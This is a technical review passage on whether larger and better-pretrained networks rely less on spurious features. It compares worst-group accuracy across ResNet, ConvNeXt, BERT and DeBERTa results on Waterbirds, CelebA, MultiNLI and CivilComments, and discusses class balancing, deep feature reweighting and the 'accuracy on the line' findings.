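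Within each series, Pham and colleagues kept the training settings the same and trained each network until its average training accuracy was at or near 100%. They averaged each group's error over the last ten epochs to reduce noise, and repeated the experiments on reshuffled data with the same group proportions. Besides Waterbirds, MultiNLI and the usual CelebA hair-colour task, they used a second CelebA task in which the network detects lipstick and the spurious attribute is earrings.

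With pretrained weights, larger networks had lower worst-group error on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, whether the extra size came from depth or width. On both CelebA tasks, size made little difference. With random weights, size made little difference on any dataset.

The largest gain the paper quotes is on Waterbirds, where a pretrained ResNet-152 had a worst-group error "approximately 18.39%" lower than a pretrained ResNet-18. The paper does not state whether this means percentage points or a relative reduction. If the ResNet-18's error was 60%, the ResNet-152's would be about 42% if the figure means percentage points and 49% if it is relative, so the larger network would still fail on a large share of its worst group.

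The ResNet-18 width series is the most informative comparison. Widening the network helped on Waterbirds when each width was pretrained separately on ImageNet, but not when each started from random weights, even though the target data and objective were the same. The effect of width therefore depends on whether the wider network also brings better features from pretraining. The learning rate differed between the two series (0.001 and 0.01) but was the same for all widths within each.

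The flat results for networks trained from random weights are weaker evidence that size is harmless, at least on Waterbirds. The ResNet-50 that Kirichenko and colleagues trained from scratch on that dataset misclassified nearly all of its worst group, so its accuracy on that group had little room to fall.

Pham and colleagues also used ERM to repeat the two width experiments from 2020. On Waterbirds, worst-group error fell as they added random features, then stayed at around 50% beyond 1,000 features. On the CelebA hair-colour task, the error fell slightly before levelling off. These results are consistent with the 2020 finding that ERM-trained models do badly at every size, with no sign that the widest models do worst.

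Bombari and Mondelli's theory also predicts a flat curve for very large models trained by ERM without a penalty. Maity and colleagues' regression model suggests why size might even help a little. Part of a minority group's error comes from noise in the training outputs, and once the model has more random features than examples, this part shrinks as the model grows, however much the two groups differ.

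Even so, choosing a larger network is a weak remedy compared with using group labels. Pham and colleagues compared their ERM results with published Group DRO results and found that Group DRO's WGA was higher by about 45 points on Waterbirds, 30 on CelebA and 10 on MultiNLI. They recommend larger pretrained networks only when group labels are unavailable.

### Pretrained networks with class balancing

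*The Group Robustness is in the Details* tested whether class imbalance hides the benefit of size. It used six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2 and three sizes of Swin on images, and five sizes of BERT on text. The networks ranged from 3.4 million to just over 100 million parameters. Within each family, all sizes were pretrained on the same data, which was ImageNet-1k for the image networks and books and Wikipedia for BERT.

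The researchers fine-tuned each network with three random seeds and no early stopping, to measure the full effect of overfitting. On CelebA, they trained for about three times as many steps as usual. They compared four forms of class balancing: discarding data from the larger class (subsetting), drawing from the smaller class more often (upsampling), giving the smaller class's loss more weight (upweighting), and a mixture that discards some of the larger class and then upsamples the smaller one.

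These methods affect the minority groups very differently. On CelebA and CivilComments, upsampling and upweighting raised WGA early in training, but it then fell to about the level without balancing. The researchers attribute this to overfitting. On CelebA, for example, upsampling draws each blond person 5.7 times as often as each non-blond person, so the network sees the same 1,387 blond men repeatedly.

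Subsetting worked best on CelebA because it keeps every blond man while discarding most people who aren't blond, which raises the share of blond men in the training set from 0.9% to 2.9%. It made results worse on Waterbirds because landbirds are the larger class there, and discarding most of them reduces the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56.

For each dataset, the table shows the method that gave the largest network its highest WGA. The largest network is ConvNeXt-V2 Base for images and BERT-Base for comments. MultiNLI is missing because its classes are already balanced.

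| Dataset | Size of larger class relative to smaller | Best method | WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 3.3 | Mixture, first reduced to 2 to 1 | 81.1% |
| CelebA | 5.7 | Subsetting | 74.1% |
| CivilComments | 7.9 | Mixture, first reduced to 3 to 1 | 77.6% |

Choosing the method by accuracy on the worst *class*, which requires no group labels, led to the same three choices.

With suitable balancing, larger networks generally had higher WGA. The gain was up to 12 points among networks that fitted all their training data and up to 40 points among those that did not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, WGA stayed flat or fell as the networks grew. Average training accuracy rose with size in every case, so it could not be used to detect this difference.

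The 40-point figure needs careful interpretation. The paper links MultiNLI, which no BERT fitted completely, to the large gains among networks that did not fit their data. MultiNLI needs no class balancing, so balancing cannot explain a gain there. The smallest BERT has only two layers and 4.4 million parameters, so much of its low WGA may reflect difficulty with the task itself rather than reliance on negation words.

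Swin followed the same pattern as ConvNeXt-V2. Swin-Small differs from Swin-Tiny only in depth, and Swin-Base differs from Swin-Small only in width. The three smallest ConvNeXt-V2 models also differ only in width. Some of the pretrained series therefore included changes in width alone, as did the experiments by Pham and colleagues.

### The CivilComments exception

CivilComments was the main exception. Even with suitable balancing, WGA fell slightly once BERT was large enough to fit every training comment, whereas on Waterbirds and CelebA it kept rising well past the size at which models could fit all the training data. Without suitable balancing, WGA also fell most steeply on CivilComments.

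The researchers do not have a firm explanation. They suggest that the spurious features in Waterbirds and CelebA may not be informative enough, relative to the core features, for extra model size to do harm. Sagawa and colleagues varied this ratio of informativeness in their synthetic data.

The ratio can be high even when the spurious cue is weak, as the mention of an identity is in CivilComments, if the core feature is noisy. Whether a comment is toxic is partly a matter of opinion, so two similar comments may have different labels. A network can fit such labels only by memorizing some of them. This might explain why fitting the training data perfectly did harm on CivilComments but not on the image datasets, although no experiment has tested this explanation here.

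### A rerun of the ResNet experiments

*The Group Robustness is in the Details* also reran Pham and colleagues' pretrained ResNet experiments, from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, with its own training settings. On Waterbirds, class balancing made the trend with size much more favourable, whether the whole network or only the last layer was trained. On CelebA, balancing greatly raised WGA at every size but didn't change the trend.

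On CelebA, balancing can raise the WGA of all networks without making larger ones any better than smaller ones. Architecture also seems to matter, because ConvNeXt-V2 improved with size after balancing.

The paper's conclusion that size helps *only* with suitable class balancing is too strong as a general rule, because Pham and colleagues found gains on Waterbirds without balancing. They used SGD, whereas the later paper used a version of Adam for full fine-tuning, so the training settings may explain the difference.

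The amount of pretraining data probably matters too. Without class balancing, the networks that Ghosal and Li compared did better on Waterbirds with every increase in size after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, but not after pretraining on ImageNet-1k. Class balancing may therefore matter most when pretraining is limited.

This comparison comes close to varying size and pretraining separately. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a gap between two pretraining recipes for the same transformer. Together, these results suggest that parameter count is a poor guide to the core features a network learns unless one also knows how well the network was pretrained.

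### Reweighting and discarding data

*The Group Robustness is in the Details* mistakenly describes the 2020 result as harm from width under ERM with unbalanced classes. The harm appeared only under group reweighting, and this error obscures what the two studies have in common.

Once we correct this, the results look alike. In the 2020 experiments, reweighting the groups worked for small models but not for models wide enough to fit all the training data. In the later study, upweighting the smaller class worked early in training but not after the network had trained long enough to fit the data closely. In both studies, weighting was little better than no weighting once the fit was close.

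Discarding data held up better in both studies, provided that it did not remove the rare examples, as class-balanced subsetting did on Waterbirds.

Discarding data can hurt performance even when it balances the groups exactly. In the regression model of Maity and colleagues, subsampling helped the minority most when the two groups followed very different patterns or the majority was very large. When the groups followed similar patterns, very large models did slightly better with all the data.

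The training objective can therefore explain the falling curves in the 2020 study, and pretraining can explain many of the rising ones elsewhere. But the two explanations have not been fully separated, because no experiment in the table fine-tuned pretrained networks of several sizes with group reweighting. The closest is the random-features experiment on Waterbirds, which kept the pretrained ResNet-18 frozen. It shows that pretrained features alone do not prevent the harm, but it did not test what happens when the features improve with size.

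A direct test would be to fine-tune the pretrained ResNet-18s of different widths with ERM, with group reweighting and on a group-balanced subset, then train randomly initialized networks of the same widths in the same three ways for comparison. If worst-group accuracy (WGA) fell with width under reweighting for both pretrained and randomly initialized networks, the objective would be the main cause. If it fell only for the randomly initialized networks, pretraining would be preventing the drop in the wider networks.

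### Fewer images to memorize

The memorization argument suggests why pretrained scale and width could have opposite effects. A network that can fit every image may favour whichever feature leaves it fewer images to memorize. Width at fixed data gives a model more room to memorize, while better pretraining may reduce the number of images it *needs* to memorize if it uses the core feature. The explanation has four steps, and the evidence for them is uneven:

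1. **Extra capacity can do harm when the features stay the same.** Sagawa and colleagues tested this directly with random features on Waterbirds, under group reweighting.
2. **Larger pretrained networks make the core feature easier to read.** DFR results support this for several families, including DINOv2 on Waterbirds and BERT on MultiNLI.
3. **These networks therefore need to memorize fewer images.** This is an inference, since none of the studies of pretrained scale counted memorized images at each size.
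4. **Less need to memorize is the reason that they rely less on the spurious feature.** This is also an inference, and other explanations are possible.

The DINOv2 results allow a rough check of the third step. A classifier that used only the background would have to memorize the 240 minority images in the Waterbirds training set. If a classifier that used only the bird had the same error rate on the training set as DFR has on its worst test group, it would have to memorize that fraction of the 4,795 training images.

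| DINOv2 size | Worst-group error after DFR | Estimated images to memorize using only the bird | WGA with last layer fitted on skewed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 9.6% | 460 | 72.7% |
| Base | 6.0% | 288 | 84.0% |
| Large | 2.9% | 139 | 89.3% |
| Giant | 3.6% | 173 | 92.8% |

By this estimate, the background requires less memorization for the two smaller networks, and the bird requires less for the two larger ones. This correctly predicts higher WGA for the larger networks, but WGA rises steadily instead of jumping when the estimate drops below 240. WGA also rises from Large to Giant, even though the estimate goes up. A gradual change is plausible because a classifier can combine both features. The estimate is also probably too high, since it applies the worst group's error to every image.

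In the random-features experiment, adding features past the interpolation threshold makes the minority images easier to fit individually, but the frozen ResNet-18 still limits how well any model built on it can recognize the bird.

The explanation also fits the flat CelebA results of Pham and colleagues. Izmailov and colleagues found that pretraining adds little to the features a ResNet-50 learns on CelebA, so better pretraining should not help much there. The explanation fits less well with ConvNeXt-V2, which improved with size on CelebA once the classes were balanced.

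### Doubts about the memorization explanation

The fourth step assumes that training finds the max-margin classifier or something close to it. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* gives some reason to doubt this. It reports that the last layer of pretrained, fine-tuned networks approached the max-margin solution extremely slowly when retrained, and that the smallest margin on the training data was a poor predictor of group accuracy. These tests fitted only the last layer, on held-out data, so they do not rule out a max-margin effect when the whole network trains. But they show that ordinary training may end far from the theoretical limit.

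Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, offer an explanation that does not need memorization. They analyse a linear model trained with squared loss on data that form clusters, such as birds grouped by background. In the simplest case, the cluster centres are at right angles to one another. The weight on the direction of cluster k then has the size

w_k = π_k‖μ_k‖ / (V + π_k‖μ_k‖²),

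where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, ‖μ_k‖ is the distance of its centre from zero, and V is the average variance within the clusters.

When V is close to zero, π_k cancels, so rare clusters get as much weight as common ones whose centres are equally far from the origin. When V is larger, the clusters are more spread out and the common ones dominate. Suppose two majority groups each have 47.5% of the data, two minority groups each have 2.5%, and all four centres are at distance 1 from the origin. Each majority direction then gets about 4.1 times the weight of a minority direction at V = 0.1, but only about 1.4 times at V = 0.01.

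Lim and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small non-linear network trained on four clusters in two dimensions. The share of data in each cluster moved the decision boundary only when the clusters were spread out. For the linear case, they also proved that a strong penalty on large outputs does not remove the reliance on the majority clusters. A preference for large margins is therefore not the only possible cause.

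This suggests another way pretrained scale could help. If larger pretrained networks placed images of the same group closer together, a last layer would give the minority groups more weight, even if it memorized nothing. Widening a model on fixed features would not do this. Lim and colleagues did not test this idea. Real groups are also not at right angles, since waterbirds on land share the bird with waterbirds on water and the background with landbirds on land.

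Their measurements on real images also show that pretraining does not always make the core feature the easier one to learn. They used a score called availability, defined for a set of labels g as

A = gᵀKg / (‖g‖²‖K‖).

Each entry of the matrix K measures how much a training step on one image changes the network's output for another. Labels have high availability when the network can learn them quickly. For a pretrained ResNet-18 on 500 training images, labels based on the shortcut had higher availability than the true labels on both Waterbirds and CelebA.

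Pretraining had not made the bird easier to learn than the background for the ResNet-18. Pham and colleagues found that the ResNet-18 also had a much higher worst-group error on Waterbirds than the pretrained ResNet-152. If the larger network does better because it learns core features more easily, the gap in availability should narrow or reverse between the ResNet-18 and the ResNet-152, but Lim and colleagues measured that gap only for the ResNet-18.

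## Whether the gains from scale follow in-distribution accuracy

Larger pretrained networks are usually more accurate on both in-distribution test data and minority groups. Size itself may therefore not explain their better core features, and any other change that raised in-distribution accuracy by the same amount might help just as much. Comparing networks with the same in-distribution accuracy can test this. If the larger ones still have higher worst-group accuracy (WGA), size helps beyond its effect on in-distribution accuracy.

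### Accuracy on the line

Several earlier studies collected new versions of well-known test sets and found that a model's accuracy on the original set closely predicted its accuracy on the new one. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) showed that this pattern holds much more widely. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers, and tested each one on data like its training data and on data that differed from it. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line for many datasets.

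The fit is closest on a probit scale, which converts an accuracy into the number of standard deviations above the mean a point must be for that share of a bell curve to lie below it, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The line explained 99.6% of the variation (R² = 0.996) among 219 ImageNet models tested on a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set. On FMOW, the satellite-image dataset, R² was 0.984 for 162 models, and the second measure was accuracy on later images from the worst-performing region.

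Miller and colleagues also varied model size, regularization and training length within families of models. On both FMOW and a newer version of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, these changes moved models only along the line. Model size therefore improved accuracy on the shifted data only as much as in-distribution accuracy predicted.

Pretraining on ImageNet sometimes changed the relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. On FMOW, pretrained networks followed the same line as networks trained from scratch, but on wildlife photographs from camera traps they followed a different one.

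The linear relationship was also absent in some cases. On Camelyon17, the tissue-image dataset, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on images from a new hospital.

### Why a spurious feature can break the line

Miller and colleagues proved that a line appears in a simple setting. Each class is a round Gaussian cloud of points, and the shift rescales the distance between the clouds by a factor α and the spread by a factor γ. It also moves the clouds in a random direction. With many dimensions, any linear classifier then has approximately

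Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy),

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit conversion. If α/γ = 0.7, for example, a classifier with 80% in-distribution accuracy has 72% on the shifted data, and one with 95% has 88%.

The proof requires that the direction of the shift not depend on the classifier. Spurious correlations violate this condition because the feature that training favors has the opposite relationship to the label in the minority groups.

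To illustrate, suppose the core feature adds c to the score for the correct label, the spurious feature adds s for majority examples and subtracts s for minority examples, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Majority accuracy is Φ(c + s) and minority accuracy is Φ(c − s), where Φ converts standard deviations back into accuracy. The table assumes that 95% of the examples belong to the majority.

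| Classifier | c | s | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | In-distribution accuracy | Accuracy with s removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.0 | 1.0 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 95.3% | 84.1% |
| Stronger core feature | 1.5 | 1.0 | 99.4% | 69.1% | 97.9% | 93.3% |
| Stronger spurious feature | 1.0 | 1.5 | 99.4% | 30.9% | 96.0% | 84.1% |

Both changes raise in-distribution accuracy, but one raises minority accuracy by 19 points and the other lowers it by 19. Removing s, which is roughly what deep feature reweighting (DFR) aims to do, prevents the fall, but a stronger spurious feature still raises in-distribution accuracy without improving the last column. So whether worst-group accuracy follows in-distribution accuracy depends on where the extra accuracy comes from, which only experiments can determine.

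### Worst-group accuracy in 236 fine-tuned networks

Izmailov and colleagues plotted the in-distribution accuracy of their 236 fine-tuned image networks against base WGA and DFR WGA, and fitted a straight line to each plot.

Worst-group accuracy after deep feature reweighting (DFR) had a strong positive linear correlation with in-distribution accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and FMOW, but not on the chest X-rays. Vision transformers and convolutional networks followed the same trend.

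Base WGA was linearly related to in-distribution accuracy on FMOW and, roughly, on the X-rays. On Waterbirds, many networks had a base WGA of about 20% regardless of their in-distribution accuracy. On CelebA, the relationship disappeared among the best networks, whose base WGA was between 40% and 50%.

The linear trends between DFR WGA and in-distribution accuracy do not follow automatically from how the two are calculated. In-distribution accuracy gives the smallest groups so little weight that a 70-point fall in accuracy on waterbirds on land would lower it by only 0.8 points. The two measures also come from different classifiers, because in-distribution accuracy uses the network's original last layer and DFR WGA uses the new one.

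On the X-rays, by contrast, the way the overall score is calculated probably explains part of the line for base scores. The overall score is the AUC for healthy patients against all sick patients, which is a weighted average of the AUCs for sick patients with and without a chest drain. In the validation data, 204 of the 504 sick patients have no drain, so the lower of the two AUCs has a large weight in the overall score.

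Izmailov and colleagues suggest that DFR behaved differently on the X-rays because no healthy patient in the data is known to have a drain, so relying on the drain does not necessarily harm any group.

A linear relationship doesn't establish that higher in-distribution accuracy *causes* better core features, since an embedding that describes birds more precisely should raise both scores. A larger network could then be more accurate because its core features are better, and in-distribution accuracy would only be an indicator of their quality.

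### Language models on MultiNLI

The plots of image networks do not identify the larger models, but Izmailov and colleagues report MultiNLI results separately for two sizes each of BERT and DeBERTa. A straight line fitted to these four models has a slope of 1.37 and an r² above 0.99, and all four lie within 0.4 points of it.

Moving from BERT-Base to BERT-Large raised in-distribution accuracy by 2.3 points. The line predicts a gain of 3.2 points in DFR WGA from this, and the actual gain was 2.8. For DeBERTa, the predicted gain was 1.8 points and the actual gain was 2.5. The gaps between predicted and actual gains are smaller than the effect of changing the training settings, so there is no sign that size helped beyond its effect on in-distribution accuracy.

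A line can fit four points well by chance. A harder test is whether it also predicts the DFR WGA of models not used to fit it. Izmailov and colleagues trained several other versions of BERT-Base, with different pretraining or stronger weight decay.

| Version of BERT-Base | In-distribution accuracy | DFR WGA predicted by the line | Actual DFR WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual pretraining | 80.5% | 71.2% | 72.0% |
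| No pretraining | 59.1% | 41.8% | 45.4% |
| Weight decay of 1 | 81.4% | 72.4% | 74.6% |
| Weight decay of 3 | 74.5% | 62.9% | 66.0% |
| Weight decay of 10 | 63.5% | 47.9% | 39.9% |

The prediction for the network without pretraining is off by less than 4 points, even though its accuracy is 23 points below that of any model used to fit the line. In-distribution accuracy therefore predicted core-feature quality fairly well, whether the accuracy came from size, design or pretraining. The line's predictions were less accurate under very strong weight decay. A weight decay of 1 also lowered in-distribution accuracy by 0.9 points but raised DFR WGA by 0.8, although a difference that small could be noise.

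### Whether the gap shrinks with size

In *AGRO*, a paper about discovering groups automatically, Paranjape, Dasigi and colleagues (2022) compared the average and worst-group accuracy of several language models trained on MultiNLI with ERM. They concluded that larger models and better pretraining raise both accuracies but leave the gap between them unchanged.

| Model | Batch size, epochs | Average accuracy | WGA | Gap |
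|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 32, 3 | 82.8% | 65.9% | 17.0 points |
| RoBERTa-Base | 32, 3 | 86.7% | 73.0% | 13.7 points |
| RoBERTa-Base | 128, 15 | 87.0% | 77.3% | 9.7 points |
| DeBERTa-Base | 128, 15 | 87.0% | 84.8% | 2.2 points |
| DeBERTa-Large | 128, 15 | 90.9% | 80.6% | 10.2 points |

The gap ranges from 2 to 17 points, so these figures don't support a constant gap. For RoBERTa-Base (a version of BERT with improved pretraining), it shrank by 4 points when only the batch size and training length changed. The small gap for DeBERTa-Base is doubtful, because the same paper elsewhere gives WGAs between 74.0% and 78.0% for what appears to be the same network. Only DeBERTa comes in two sizes, so the only direct comparison of sizes depends on this doubtful figure.

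Izmailov and colleagues' figures for the base networks are more useful here. The gap fell from 16.2 to 14.0 points between the two sizes of BERT and rose from 8.5 to 9.0 between the two sizes of DeBERTa. Size alone therefore changed the gap little, which is close to what Paranjape and colleagues concluded.

However, the gap is a poor measure of whether size helps the worst group in particular, because it has to close as average accuracy approaches 100%. The ratio of worst-group error to average error avoids this problem. In the same results, it was 1.9 for BERT-Base, BERT-Large and DeBERTa-Large, and 1.8 for DeBERTa-Base, so the better models reduced both error rates by nearly the same proportion.

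The gap can shrink a great deal on other datasets. On Waterbirds, Paranjape and colleagues found that a ViT had an accuracy of 84.2% on average and 52.6% on waterbirds on land, a gap of 32 points. BEiT-Large, a transformer pretrained by filling in hidden patches of images, reached 97.8% and 90.2%, a gap of less than 8 points. The two networks were pretrained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

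### Six image networks on one line

In-distribution accuracy might also explain differences between architectures. Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned three vision transformers and three BiT convolutional networks on Waterbirds after ImageNet-21k pretraining. A single line fits the six models reasonably well (r² = 0.90), with worst-group accuracy rising 2.3 points for each extra point of average accuracy.

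| Network | Average accuracy | WGA | WGA predicted by the line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 96.8% | 89.3% | 86.3% | +3.0 |
| ViT-S/16 | 96.3% | 85.5% | 85.3% | +0.1 |
| ViT-Ti/16 | 89.5% | 71.7% | 69.9% | +1.8 |
| BiT-M-R50x3 | 94.9% | 80.5% | 82.1% | −1.6 |
| BiT-M-R101x1 | 94.1% | 77.5% | 80.2% | −2.7 |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | 92.1% | 75.1% | 75.7% | −0.6 |

Adjusting for average accuracy shrinks the 10.4-point gap between ViT-S/16 and BiT-M-R50x1, which are nearly the same size, to 0.7 points. The lead of ViT-B/16 over the largest BiT network shrinks less, from 8.8 points to 4.6. All three transformers also lie above the line and all three BiT networks below it, by an average of 1.6 points in each direction, so the transformers may still have some advantage.

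This example is much weaker than its r² suggests. It has only six points, and the smallest transformer, which did far worse than the others in its family, strongly influences the slope. How Ghosal and colleagues calculated the average matters even more, and they do not describe the weighting.

Their ImageNet-1k results suggest that average accuracy is a plain average over the test images. DeiT-B, a transformer with the same architecture as ViT-B, had 85.9% average accuracy and 44.6% WGA. If the groups were weighted by their share of the training set, the minority groups would count for only 5% of the average, so accuracy on the majority groups could be at most about 88%. That would be unusually low, since networks that rely on the background normally do very well on those groups.

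The backgrounds in the test set are balanced, so the minority groups make up half of a plain average. If accuracy rose by 2 points in both minority groups and majority accuracy stayed the same, the average would rise by 1 point. That would give a slope of 2, close to the 2.3 in the example, just from how the average is computed. The line may therefore be weak evidence of how in-distribution accuracy relates to core features.

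The ImageNet-1k networks also include a clear exception. BiT-S-R50x1 had practically the same average accuracy as DeiT-B, at 86.3%, but its WGA was nearly 19 points higher, at 63.5%. If the line from the table is extended to lower accuracies, the three BiT-S networks are within 4 points of it, while the three DeiT networks are 12 to 17 points below it. Architecture or pretraining recipe can evidently make a large difference to WGA at the same average accuracy.

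On the grey-hair task in CelebA, average accuracy explained almost none of the variation in WGA among the six ImageNet-21k networks (r² = 0.06). ViT-S/16 had the lowest average accuracy but the second-highest WGA. These results are weak evidence about whether WGA follows average accuracy, because the averages span only 1.1 points, less than the 1.2-point standard deviation between runs of BiT-M-R50x1 alone.

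### Curved lines

More recent studies have looked directly at how spurious correlations affect the line. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of six datasets, varying the architecture, training length and other settings. Three of the datasets, including Waterbirds, had a spurious correlation, and the other three had a rare group but no spurious correlation.

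Plotting majority-group accuracy against minority-group accuracy gave a curve called a "moon shape". When majority accuracy was low, models with higher majority accuracy had lower minority accuracy. Past a turning point, both rose together. The same curve appeared among models trained for the same number of epochs, models trained from scratch, and models trained with methods such as Group DRO.

The spurious correlation was an important cause of the curvature. On the probit scale, the relationship became a straight line for the three datasets without a spurious correlation but stayed curved for the other three. Liang and colleagues then varied the strength of the correlation in a set of 10,000 small photographs of birds, cars, horses and planes, which models had to sort into things that fly and things that stay on land. They kept the proportions of vehicles and animals fixed. The more strongly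 the label correlated with whether the object was a vehicle or an animal, the more the relationship curved.

Such a curve can arise with two classes when the majority is 90% of the data. A classifier that guesses has 50% accuracy on both the majority and the minority. One that relies only on the spurious feature has 100% accuracy on the majority and 0% on the minority, and one that relies only on a perfect core feature has 100% on both. Across these three classifiers, in-distribution accuracy rises from 50% to 90% to 100%, while minority accuracy falls from 50% to 0% and then rises to 100%.

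Because of this curve, increasing a model's size can raise or lower minority accuracy for the same gain in in-distribution accuracy, depending on how accurate the network already is. This may be why the MultiNLI models, which already did fairly well on their worst group, all improved together. It could also explain the cluster of Waterbirds networks with a base worst-group accuracy of about 20%. But the curve is narrow, so in-distribution accuracy still helps predict a network's minority accuracy once the curve's shape is known.

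### Lines that run the other way

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases in which higher in-distribution accuracy went with *lower* accuracy on shifted data. Their main experiment used Camelyon17:

1. Take ten DenseNet-121 networks, trained with different random seeds, and freeze everything but the last layer.
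2. Retrain the last layer of each one with ten further seeds, for between 1 and 10 epochs. This gives 1,000 classifiers.
3. Repeat the retraining with an extra term in the loss that pushes 24 copies of the last layer to rely on different features. This gives another 24,000 classifiers.
4. For each frozen network separately, plot accuracy on familiar hospitals against accuracy on a new one.

Among classifiers trained in the ordinary way, accuracy on the new hospital tended to fall as in-distribution accuracy rose. This trade-off was obvious among the more varied classifiers. In several cases, both accuracies rose up to a point, after which further in-distribution gains came with lower accuracy on the new hospital.

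On Waterbirds, Teney and colleagues trained standard networks with ERM, class balancing and several other methods, using ten seeds each, and recorded accuracy on in-distribution and shifted data after every epoch. The two accuracies showed a clear trade-off, both between methods and within individual runs, where they peaked at different epochs.

They argue that earlier studies missed such patterns because of how those studies sampled models. When they kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for 10 epochs and plotted all ten frozen networks together, the downward trend disappeared and the points formed a nearly vertical band.

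This criticism could apply to Izmailov and colleagues, who trained every network on a given dataset for the same number of epochs with the same settings. It affects their conclusion about base WGA more than their conclusion about DFR WGA, because DFR WGA barely changed with training length. It also has little bearing on size, because Teney and colleagues demonstrated none of their trade-offs by enlarging a network.

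Label noise is another possible cause. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy labels combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can be enough to make the correlation negative, and proved a lower bound on the error of a linear classifier on shifted data. A model has to use irrelevant features to fit wrong labels, and those features can cause errors when the data change. This might also explain the slight fall in WGA on CivilComments once BERT could fit every comment, though this is untested.

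The clearest case in which size itself reverses the positive relationship between average accuracy and WGA is still the 2020 CelebA experiment by Sagawa and colleagues. Among their reweighted networks, the widest had the highest average accuracy but the lowest base WGA.

### ImageNet accuracy as a guide

People who choose a vision-language model for zero-shot use often have no in-distribution accuracy to go by, so they look at its ImageNet accuracy instead. Among the 194 models that Sarridis and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and worst-group accuracy (WGA) was 0.68 on CelebA but only 0.27 on UrbanCars.

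Models with similar ImageNet accuracy sometimes differed widely on UrbanCars. A SigLIP model with 83.1% accuracy on ImageNet had a worst-group accuracy of 86.4%, while a larger model with 83.0% on ImageNet had a worst-group accuracy of 31.2%. The 55-point difference is far too large to be noise from the small test groups.

Combining these correlations with those for model size gives a rough answer to whether size matters at equal ImageNet accuracy. If r_SW is the correlation between size and WGA, r_SA the correlation between size and ImageNet accuracy, and r_AW the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and WGA, the partial correlation is

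(r_SW − r_SA · r_AW) / √((1 − r_SA²)(1 − r_AW²)).

It estimates how closely size and WGA would be related among models with the same ImageNet accuracy. The same formula works for the amount of training data.

| Property | CelebA WGA, raw | CelebA WGA, at equal ImageNet accuracy | UrbanCars WGA, raw | UrbanCars WGA, at equal ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.19 |
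| Amount of training data | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.32 |

On CelebA, larger models had higher WGA only to the extent that they were also more accurate on ImageNet. On UrbanCars, larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones with the same ImageNet accuracy. The amount of training data, by contrast, was still related to WGA on both benchmarks after accounting for ImageNet accuracy. These estimates are uncertain because many of the 194 models share training data or a design, and the UrbanCars correlations depend on prompt wording.

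The UrbanCars results are good evidence against choosing a zero-shot model by its ImageNet accuracy, but much weaker evidence against the lines that Izmailov and colleagues found, which relate WGA to accuracy on the task's own data after the network has trained on it. A model can be good at sorting photographs into 1,000 ImageNet classes while its prompts for telling urban cars from country cars match the wrong images. A WGA of 31.2%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, points to such a mismatch or to heavy reliance on the scene, and ImageNet accuracy would not reveal either problem.

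## Whether larger models learn core features from the biased data or bring them along

A larger network may recognize birds well after training on Waterbirds because it learned to from that dataset, or because it already could after pretraining. Measuring its worst-group accuracy with deep feature reweighting (DFR) after fine-tuning doesn't show which explanation is right. Izmailov and colleagues therefore also applied DFR *before* fine-tuning, by fitting a new last layer to embeddings from the pretrained weights. If a larger network is already ahead at that point, its lead doesn't come from learning more from the biased data.

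### Scores before and after fine-tuning

The ResNet-50 scores on CelebA come from Kirichenko and colleagues and the rest from Izmailov and colleagues.

| Dataset | Network | DFR WGA before | DFR WGA after | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 88.2% | 92.9% | 4.7 |
| Waterbirds | ConvNeXt-Large (ImageNet-22k) | 94% | 94.3% | 0.3 |
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 73.1% | 88.3% | 15.2 |
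| CelebA | Best network at each stage | 88.3% | 92.2% | 3.9 |
| MultiNLI | BERT-Base | 37.4% | 73.8% | 36.4 |
| MultiNLI | BERT-Large | 34.4% | 76.6% | 42.2 |
| MultiNLI | DeBERTa-Base | 58.5% | 82.3% | 23.8 |
| MultiNLI | DeBERTa-Large | 61.8% | 84.8% | 23.0 |

On Waterbirds, fine-tuning added little to the ResNet-50's score and almost nothing to ConvNeXt-Large's. Izmailov and colleagues were surprised that most networks gained so little, but less surprised by ConvNeXt-Large's high score before fine-tuning, because many Waterbirds bird types are also classes in ImageNet-22k. They conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main test of feature learning, especially for networks with large-scale pretraining. A feature extractor that was never trained on the skewed images can score 94%, so a high score is weak evidence of what a network learns from them.

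Pretraining also contributed more than the biased data to the best Waterbirds score, 97.2%. An extra round of ImageNet-1k training raised ConvNeXt-Large's score by about 3 points. Fine-tuning on Waterbirds raised the score of the version without that extra round by about a tenth as much.

The other datasets are better tests. On CelebA, FMOW and the chest X-rays, fine-tuning improved the DFR score of every network that Izmailov and colleagues tried. They argue that networks must learn features from the FMOW and X-ray data, because satellite images and X-rays look so unlike ImageNet photographs. The gains were largest on MultiNLI. Before fine-tuning, both BERT models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing among three classes. Because DFR tests only for information that a linear classifier can use, these low scores don't prove that the pretrained models lacked the information.

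### The gain at small and large sizes

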